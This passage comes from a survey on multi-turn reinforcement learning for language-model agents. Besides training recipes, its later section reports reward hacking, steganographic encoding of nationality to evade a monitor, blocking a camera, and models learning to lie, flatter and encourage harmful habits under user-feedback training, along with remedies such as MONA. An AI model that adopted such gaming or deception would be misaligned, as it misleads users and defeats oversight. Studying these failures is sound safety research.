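To remedy this, the team trained only on tasks where the model's runs had mixed results. Keeping the three quarters of tasks with the most varied rewards extended stable PPO training on FrozenLake from 100 to 140 updates, and keeping only half prevented the collapse. GRPO benefited less. It also helped to remove the KL penalty, let the probabilities of good actions rise further in each update, and collect new runs before every update.

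Even in stable training, the average length of the model's reasoning in Sokoban fell from 307 tokens to about 90 over 200 updates. Leaving the reasoning out made little difference to success in Sokoban and raised the score from 19 to 26 per cent on a version with new symbols. Some runs earned a high reward despite incoherent reasoning, so rewarding the outcome provided little incentive for better reasoning.

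A year later, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, described a collapse that the usual measurements miss. Developers often track entropy, which is high when a model's outputs vary. But an agent could write a differently worded paragraph about planning carefully on every attempt and never mention the board in front of it. If $X$ is the situation and $Z$ the reasoning, the total variety splits into two parts:

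$$H(Z)=I(X;Z)+H(Z \mid X)$$

$H(Z \mid X)$, which developers usually measure, is how much the reasoning varies within one situation. The mutual information, $I(X;Z)$, is how much the reasoning depends on the situation, and it can fall to zero while $H(Z \mid X)$ stays high.

To estimate how much the reasoning depends on the prompt, the training program takes a piece of reasoning and checks which of, say, 64 prompts makes it most probable. If the reasoning ignores the prompt, the program picks the right one only 1.6 per cent of the time. A measure of this kind had a moderate correlation of 0.39 with final performance, so it can supplement tests of the agent but not replace them. Entropy had a weak negative correlation with final performance.

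This explanation also accounts for why the earlier remedy works. A task whose runs all earn nearly the same reward contributes little to the update, but the KL penalty and entropy bonus still apply at full strength and push in the same direction whatever the situation. Choosing the tasks with the most varied rewards at each update keeps these two terms from dominating. According to the paper, this improved performance in planning, mathematics, web navigation and programming.

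The TRACE experiments with GRPO showed that collapse can be avoided, and the starting point affects the risk. Wang and Ammanabrolu fine-tuned a model on demonstrations from ALFWorld and then trained it with RL on TextWorld, where it quickly collapsed. The reverse order also failed, although both environments are text games about moving through rooms and handling objects.

### Dividing a budget between demonstrations and RL

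Demonstrations from the right game are very effective. Wang and Ammanabrolu set a budget of 1,000 units, counting each RL episode as one unit and each demonstration as ten. The demonstrations were perfect solutions supplied by the game. The 1.5-billion-parameter model first cloned them and then trained with PPO on the small game. They used the larger game only for testing.

| Demonstrations | RL episodes | Small game, after cloning → after RL (%) | Larger game, after cloning → after RL (%) |
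|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 17 → 54 | 1 → 11 |
| 20 | 800 | 59 → 62 | 15 → 15 |
| 40 | 600 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 44 |
| 60 | 400 | 71 → 85 | 53 → 59 |
| 80 | 200 | 94 → 95 | 29 → 35 |
| 100 | 0 | 95 | 55 |

The paper recommends 60 demonstrations and 400 episodes, the mixture with the best score on the larger game. Training on 100 demonstrations without RL uses the same budget and scores ten points higher on the small game and four points lower on the larger one. That four-point difference means little, because the score after cloning falls from 53 to 29 per cent with 20 more demonstrations and rises to 55 with another 20. RL clearly improved results in the recommended mixture but worsened them in the mixture with 40 demonstrations.

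The paper also concludes that RL is essential for generalisation, but this experiment hardly supports that. A model trained by RL alone for 5,000 episodes, at five times the budget, reached 88 per cent on the small game but only 12 per cent on the larger one. Cloning 100 solutions to the small game prepared a model much better for the larger one.

Counting one demonstration as ten episodes is an assumption. The recommended mixture reached 85 per cent on the small game, close to the 88 per cent of RL alone, using 60 demonstrations and 4,600 fewer episodes. The demonstrations therefore save resources overall as long as producing one takes fewer resources than running about 77 episodes. Demonstrations are far below that limit when the game prints its own solutions, but they may be above it when an expert spends an hour on each one, and the expert will also make mistakes.

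### Recipes from 2026

In technical reports from 2026, developers combine the methods in stages. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026) describes a model for operations research, which covers problems such as scheduling and allocation. Before GRPO, the model is trained to imitate 1,410 checked demonstrations in just 25 updates. The demonstrations include 405 corrections for problems the original model never solved, so GRPO would have had no successes to reinforce on those problems.

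*Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes an agent that runs on the user's device and is trained with on-policy distillation between fine-tuning and RL. Fine-tuning makes only about one pass through each dataset, to keep the model's outputs varied. A model that has memorised its demonstrations tends to give the same response every time, so RL has no different responses to compare.

Training hard on one kind of task can weaken a model's other skills, as cloning on terminal tasks did in the PivotRL experiments. *Cowork-Gym* (2026) tests a method that may teach a model a new skill with less of this damage. The method first trains a specialist by fine-tuning, with or without RL. A fresh copy of the original model then acts in the environment and learns from the specialist by on-policy distillation.

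RL on long interactions now plays a bigger role in training the larger open models. GLM-4.5, the model that LIMI fine-tuned, had learned to act as an agent through repeated self-distillation and rewards for outcomes. *GLM-5* (2026) describes training GLM-4.5's successor with asynchronous RL on long interactions, in which the model can keep learning while other interactions are still under way. This avoids waiting for the slowest interaction, but it means training on slightly outdated data.

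None of these recipes shows that every stage is necessary, but starting with demonstrations makes sense for a model that would otherwise rarely succeed. The initial training need not rely on demonstrations alone. Zhang and colleagues found that training on early experience gave RL a better starting point than cloning alone.

### Rewarding progress along an expert's solution

An expert's solution can also supply the reward. Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, list the intermediate results in one reference solution per task, such as the lemmas in a proof. The model then works on the task in its own way, and a judge counts how many of these points it has reached. If $\phi(s)$ is that number in state $s$, the reward for a segment of the run is

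$$\hat r(s_t,a_t)=\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_t)$$

Rewarding a model for each reference token it matches would be close to imitation, while rewarding it only for a correct final answer would be ordinary RL.

Counting the points a run reaches can reward a failed run more than a successful one. Suppose a reference has ten points, including the answer. A run that follows it for nine points and then fails would earn 9, while one that finds a shortcut to the answer after three points would earn 4. Fu and colleagues therefore count a point as reached once the run has got past everything that depends on it. Reaching the answer makes all the points count, so the run that takes the shortcut earns 10.

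The rewards over a run add up to $\phi(s_T)$, the number of points at the end. So if some policy can always reach the answer, the best policy under this reward is the same as under a reward for the answer alone. On very hard tasks, there may be no such policy. A policy that always reaches nine points without an answer would then earn more than one that solves half the tasks and gets no points on the rest.

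The method gives a stronger signal on long tasks. If a task has $n$ points, one final reward, and a probability $p$ of reaching each point once the earlier ones are in place, the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio shrinks as $p^{n/2}$. With $p=0.8$, going from 10 points to 40 reduces the ratio by a factor of 28. With a reward per segment, and under some further conditions, the ratio's guaranteed minimum shrinks only as $1/\log n$, or by a factor of 1.6 for the same increase.

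The experiments follow this pattern. On synthetic mathematics problems, all the versions below trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 400 million tokens.

| Correct answers (%) | 8 steps | 16 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 13.4 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| GRPO, final answer only | 68.4 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| Points, one reward per run | 75.8 | 33.4 | 8.9 |
| Points, a reward per segment | 65.2 | 41.5 | 19.1 |

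On real mathematics problems of moderate difficulty, the method did about as well as GRPO, with 45.9 per cent correct on the test set against 44.1. Training the model to copy the same reference solutions lowered its test score from 41.6 to 26.4 per cent, and its score on the 2025 AIME competition from 51.0 to 9.8. The solutions were still useful as a list of points for the model to reach. The method also made progress on problems that the untrained model had failed in all 16 attempts, where rewarding correct answers gives almost no signal. It has not yet been tested on long agent tasks, and it needs a judge that can detect when a run has reached one of the points by an unfamiliar route.

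### Starting from an expert's situation

*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) uses recorded runs as starting points. The agent buys produce for a simulated wholesaler over 90 days. If it fails to deliver an order in full, the customer may order less in the following weeks. A new conversation starts each morning, and the agent carries information forward in notes.

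This is difficult even for the strongest models. Of 16 models tested, only GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 earned more on average than a fixed buying rule, and a scripted expert beat all 16. Models often noticed a problem without acting on it. Customers reacted to poor deliveries in 323 simulated quarters. The models connected the falling orders with their own failures in 21.4 per cent of those quarters, but they both made that connection and protected all their customers within three days in only 3.7 per cent.

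Training a model to copy successful runs failed badly. The team fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model on 65,235 tool calls from 44 profitable runs, then had it take over from day 60 in 24 cases. Faulty tool calls or overlong output ended 17 of these early, and the model never earned more than the original agent. This may be because the records left out the original models' private reasoning, so the training data showed what the expert bought but not how it had worked out the amount.

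For RL, the team restored the simulator to a morning between days 60 and 85 of a recorded run and had a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 model finish the quarter four times. A continuation earned 1 if it ended properly with more profit than the original run, and 0 otherwise. Rewarding profit in dollars worked less well. A crash counted as a loss of $65,000, so any continuation that avoided crashing looked very good by comparison, even if it did much worse than the original agent. Over four updates, the share of continuations that finished fell to 69 per cent, compared with 94 per cent under the 0-or-1 reward.

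The final test used a business that had not been used in training or tuning, and the trained and untrained models received the same instructions. Over 12 quarters each, the untrained model lost an average of $5,984 and the trained model $4,495. The difference of $1,489 has a standard error of $1,133, so it could easily be chance. Behaviour changed more clearly. The trained model withdrew its protection for customers once per quarter, compared with 5.8 times for the untrained model, and lost more than $10,000 in one quarter instead of three. It recognised the effects of empty shelves in 86 per cent of cases, about the same as the untrained model's 85 per cent. As in the work of Zhu and colleagues, the improvement seems to come more from carrying a plan through than from judging each situation better.

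The comparison between RL and copying does not isolate the effect of the training method, because the two experiments used different base models and the RL model had better instructions. With formulas and advice from wholesalers added to its instructions, untrained Qwen3.8 beat the recorded run in 37.5 per cent of cases, up from 8.3 per cent.

Keeping a promise to customers also created a new problem, because the trained model had not learned to stock enough goods to fulfil it. The model spent $11,868 per quarter on emergency purchases, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra. For about 90 per cent of the trained model's emergency purchases, it could have ordered the goods earlier on ordinary credit. Training began no earlier than day 60 of each quarter, so the model had never practised planning a quarter from the start.

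## The safety case against optimising across turns

Multi-turn RL reinforces any sequence of actions that ends in a high reward, including sequences the developer would have rejected. Suppose the support agent gets a reward of 1 when the customer clicks "solved", and it could open the conversation by warning that unsolved cases take six weeks to process. If 95 per cent of warned customers click "solved" whatever fix they get, giving the warning earns an average reward of 0.95. Asking about the device and using the answer earns an average of 0.90, so multi-turn RL would teach the agent to give the warning.

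Single-turn RL and behaviour cloning give an agent less reason to warn than multi-turn RL does. The warning earns no reward on the turn when the agent gives it, so single-turn RL ranks it below a guess. Behaviour cloning teaches the agent to warn only if the expert did.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this kind of strategy multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers would not want if they understood it. It is multi-step if it works only when at least two steps are combined. If the agent put the warning and the fix in the same message, this would be a single-step hack, and an agent trained with single-turn RL could learn it too.

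Multi-step reward hacks are probably harder to catch than single-step ones, because there are more possible sequences than single actions and an early step can interfere with the evaluation of a later one. RL can also find strategies that no expert understands. When the Go program AlphaGo played its famous move 37 against Lee Sedol, top players took it for a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. The reward in Go exactly matches the goal, which is to win, so a baffling move that wins is a good move. When the reward only roughly matches the goal, a baffling strategy with a high score may be brilliant or may be exploiting flaws in the reward, and an overseer may be unable to tell which. Developers usually deal with reward hacking by correcting the reward once they notice a problem, so hacks they never notice go uncorrected.

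### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

The remedy that Farquhar and colleagues propose is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. In state $s_t$, the two methods look for the action $a$ that achieves

$$\text{ordinary RL: } \max_a\ r(s_t,a)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=t+1}^{H-1}\gamma^{k-t}\,r(s_k,a_k)\Big] \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } \max_a\ r^I(s_t,a)+r^A(s_t,a)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to, and no later reward counts towards the action.

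In the support example, asking reduces the reward by 0.05 and a guess gets 0.50, so asking scores higher whenever the overseer's approval of the question exceeds 0.55. An accurate overseer would give it 0.95, but a rough estimate is enough. An overseer who sees no use in the six-week warning would give it little approval, so the agent would not learn to use it, even if the overseer did not recognise it as manipulation.

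A theorem in the paper shows that an agent trained with ordinary RL has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the immediate result of its action and the two rewards for that action. The MONA agent still has a reason to make its action look better to the overseer than it is.

The theorem also does not guarantee that the agent will avoid multi-step hacks, because it may stumble on one. The paper gives an example with two paths. The first has rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and the second has rewards of −1, 10 and −100. An agent that counts only the next reward takes the first path and ends up with 91, while an agent that counts the next two rewards takes the second path and ends up with −91. The more short-sighted agent gets the better long-term result by luck, and it could start a hack in the same way. Farquhar and colleagues consider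 such accidents much less dangerous than training that searches for hacks.

### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary RL on three tasks designed to encourage reward hacking. Both methods used the same rewards at each step and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

In the first task, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. When the problem was to remove consecutive duplicates from a list, the model trained with ordinary RL tested only the empty list and then wrote a program that always returned an empty list. Its training reward was high, but its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The model trained with MONA earned a lower training reward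 but did better on the separate tests. Each method had ten training runs.

The team had told the model to act as a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at these problems for RL to improve it. In early versions of the task, the model rarely tried to hack, and both methods produced safe behaviour. The experiment therefore shows what ordinary RL can reinforce, but gives little evidence of how often this happens in practice.

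The second task was to assess invented loan applications. The model first rewrote each application to omit the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The correct decision always matched nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70 per cent of the time, so covertly encoding nationality in the rewritten text would raise the reward.

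With ordinary RL, the decisions became more accurate than they could have been without information about nationality, although the monitor penalised almost nothing. The model had hidden the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably, but wrote that an English applicant with identical figures had an "extremely low margin" that needed careful consideration. Changing only the nationality on the applications sharply reduced the reward of the models trained with ordinary RL, but made little difference to the MONA models, which did about as well as is possible without using nationality.

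The monitor may not have caused the hiding. In one run the team accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model hid them anyway. The team suspects that earlier safety training had made the model less likely to mention nationality openly.

The third task, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid game in which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in. An agent that first blocks the camera's view can push in two boxes and collect the reward twice. The overseer's approval came from the value function of a policy that behaves as intended. Agents that looked only one step ahead pushed in one box, while those with a long enough horizon learned to block the camera. With noise added to the approval, the one-step agent failed more often, but a somewhat longer horizon restored good performance without the agent learning to block the camera.

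### When approval depends on outcomes

The protection disappears if the overseer bases approval on actual outcomes. In a variation on the loan task, a frozen model made a decision from each rewritten application, and the result served as the approval. The model in training again learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summary, which influenced the frozen model's decisions.

By this standard, several methods are less safe than they look. ArCHer, CollabLLM and the far-sighted version of GRPO from Jiang and colleagues all score one turn at a time, but the scores come from the results of whole conversations. Scoring turns by $Q^\pi$ keeps the benefits of multi-turn training and, by the same reasoning, the incentive for multi-step hacks. The safety of short-sighted training therefore depends on where the score comes from as well as on how many turns each update covers.

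Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval from safest to least safe:

- The overseer predicts whether the action would help if the overseer had to finish the task.
- The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent finishes the task. They expect this to be the right choice in many cases.
- A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the estimate. In the loan task, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward without telling anyone why.
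- The overseer finishes the task in a simulator, and the result becomes the approval.
- The agent finishes the task in a simulator.
- The agent finishes the task in the real environment, which is ordinary RL again.

### What MONA costs and what it asks of the overseer

MONA gives up good strategies along with bad ones if the overseer cannot see why they would work. For example, an overseer would have been unlikely to approve of AlphaGo's move 37. In theory, MONA finds the best policy if the approval equals the true future value under that policy. If the approval comes from an expert's value function instead, the agent earns at least as much reward as the expert and can earn more, which is impossible with perfect imitation.

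MONA requires that the overseer can judge each step in advance and that no single step can do unacceptable damage. It does not prevent hacks that take only one step, so other methods are needed for those. In the programming task, for example, the agent could write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers.

Farquhar and colleagues present MONA as preparation for much more capable agents. They do not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' hacks. Google DeepMind, where they worked, took a similar view in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), and added that a very powerful agent could still exploit the approval.

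*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) is a follow-up that replaces the ideal overseer with a learned one. It first confirms the original result for agents trained with PPO, using data released by the MONA team rather than new training runs. Ordinary RL ended with hacking in 91.5 per cent of runs and intended behaviour in 7.7 per cent, compared with 0 and 99.9 per cent for MONA.

Heath then trained agents on approval from two simple classifiers, one predicting intended behaviour and the other predicting hacking. The best agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9 per cent of runs. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most settings had only one run. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. A classifier that predicts hacking also needs labelled examples of it, so this version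 loses MONA's main advantage, which is that nobody has to recognise the hack.

### Manipulation learned from user feedback

In MONA's programming and loan tasks, the agent exploited a flawed evaluation by a program or a model. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when users do the evaluating. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from users simulated by language models. After each round of conversations, they trained the model to make replies from the best-rated conversations more likely and replies from the worst-rated conversations less likely.

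| Situation | Turns | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about a personal problem | 1 | To encourage harmful habits such as drug use |
| Asking a political question | 1 | To agree strongly with the user, however extreme the view |
| Booking a ticket when the booking tool fails | 2 | To lie that the booking had succeeded, or steer the user away from booking |
| Asking whether to try something harmful | 2 | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |

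The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the model had started with safety training. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed it too.

Most real users would not reward a chatbot for encouraging drug use, so the team also ran the first situation with only 2 per cent of users gullible enough to do so. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful habits, while giving the others appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original.

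Countermeasures worked only partly. Mixing in safety data had little effect, even when it made up 75 per cent of the training data. Using GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations helped in some situations, but in the booking task the model stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

The training behind these results involved little optimisation across turns, although the results are often relevant to worries about long-term planning. Two of the four situations had only one turn, so in those the model learned to flatter and encourage users with no later reward to plan for. The advice task comes closest to a multi-turn strategy, because the user's later ratings depended on whether the first reply had persuaded them to act.

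Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two. Training was unstable at that length, so they attribute the result to a weakness in their method and predict that manipulation will become more effective as long-horizon RL improves.

Early experiments used only fine-tuning on the model's best-rated conversations, which is filtered behaviour cloning repeated over several rounds. The results were similar, though the model learned more slowly and less reliably. Imitation therefore offers little protection if the conversations to imitate are selected by user ratings.

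### Whether a longer horizon makes gaming worse

In the most direct comparison, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (October 2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to counsel patients, as reported in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. The reward came from a model that predicts which replies psychologists would prefer. MindEval, a separate test of mental health conversations, measured whether the counselling was improving.

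In single-turn training, the model wrote one reply to a recorded conversation. The reward kept rising, but the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60 per cent. In multi-turn training, the model wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and the reward was their average score. The MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. The model also developed some of the same habits, such as asking several questions at once.

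Gaming thus occurred with both horizons, and the study does not show that the longer horizon made it worse. The study was also a weak test for multi-step plans, because a habit that raises the score of every reply also raises the average. The model therefore had little need to accept a lower score on one reply to raise the score of another.

Baldo and colleagues reduced the gaming without shortening the horizon. Every five training steps, a second language model searched a sample of replies for suspicious habits that earned high rewards, and wrote penalties for them. The penalties raised the final MindEval score in single-turn training from 3.37 to 3.80, and also kept scores high in multi-turn training. Retraining the reward model on about 15,000 examples of the known habits worked less well, because the policy found mostly different habits to exploit. The penalties can address only habits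 that the second model notices, whereas MONA is meant to prevent strategies that no overseer would notice.

Other sources offer less evidence. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes attempts to produce reward hacking through single-turn and multi-turn RL on programming tasks, mainly with Qwen 3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters. Neither method produced it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that rewarding only the final result leaves the intermediate steps unconstrained, so agents can find shortcuts. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) suggests that hacking may be more pronounced over long horizons, but leaves the question to future work.

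The question is becoming more practical now that researchers train assistants on ratings from whole simulated conversations. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) uses multi-turn GRPO to maximise the average rating across turns, with ratings from either a simulated user or a separate judge. Results from simulated users could overstate or understate the risk to real people. In *PRISM-X* (2026), simulated users flattered the model far more than human users did, from their first response onward. When a simulated user became more flattering, the model became less so on the next turn, whereas humans and models encouraged each other's flattery.

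### The case for keeping outcome rewards

Rewarding one turn at a time does not prevent flattery or gaming, as the single-turn results of both Williams and Baldo show. Demonstrations can also pass on an expert's bad habits, such as looking up official fixes, as the SWE-Lego teacher did. Still, imitation does not reward a model for inventing exploits that its expert never used, while training on outcomes does.

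A more serious objection to MONA is that many long tasks have no overseer who can judge the steps. Zhu and colleagues found even GPT-5.6 Sol unreliable as a judge of single tool calls, and Lv and colleagues had similar doubts about judging steps in failed software repairs. For such tasks, whether the final program works may be the only trustworthy signal, and a developer who refuses to use it may have to accept a much weaker agent. A developer could instead use an intermediate horizon, counting the next few rewards and relying on approval beyond them. This reduces the burden on the overseer but leaves room for short multi-step hacks.

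It is also hard to decide when MONA's benefits justify giving up the longer horizon. Developers who can see the hacks can penalise them directly and keep the longer horizon, but those who can't may not realise that they need MONA. For example, a coding agent might learn to leave out error checks because its programs then run faster, and its developers might blame the later failures on bad luck. They could expose the problem by training a second agent with MONA and comparing how often each agent's code fails in use. That would require MONA to work on long, realistic programming tasks, but its published tests with language models had only two steps.
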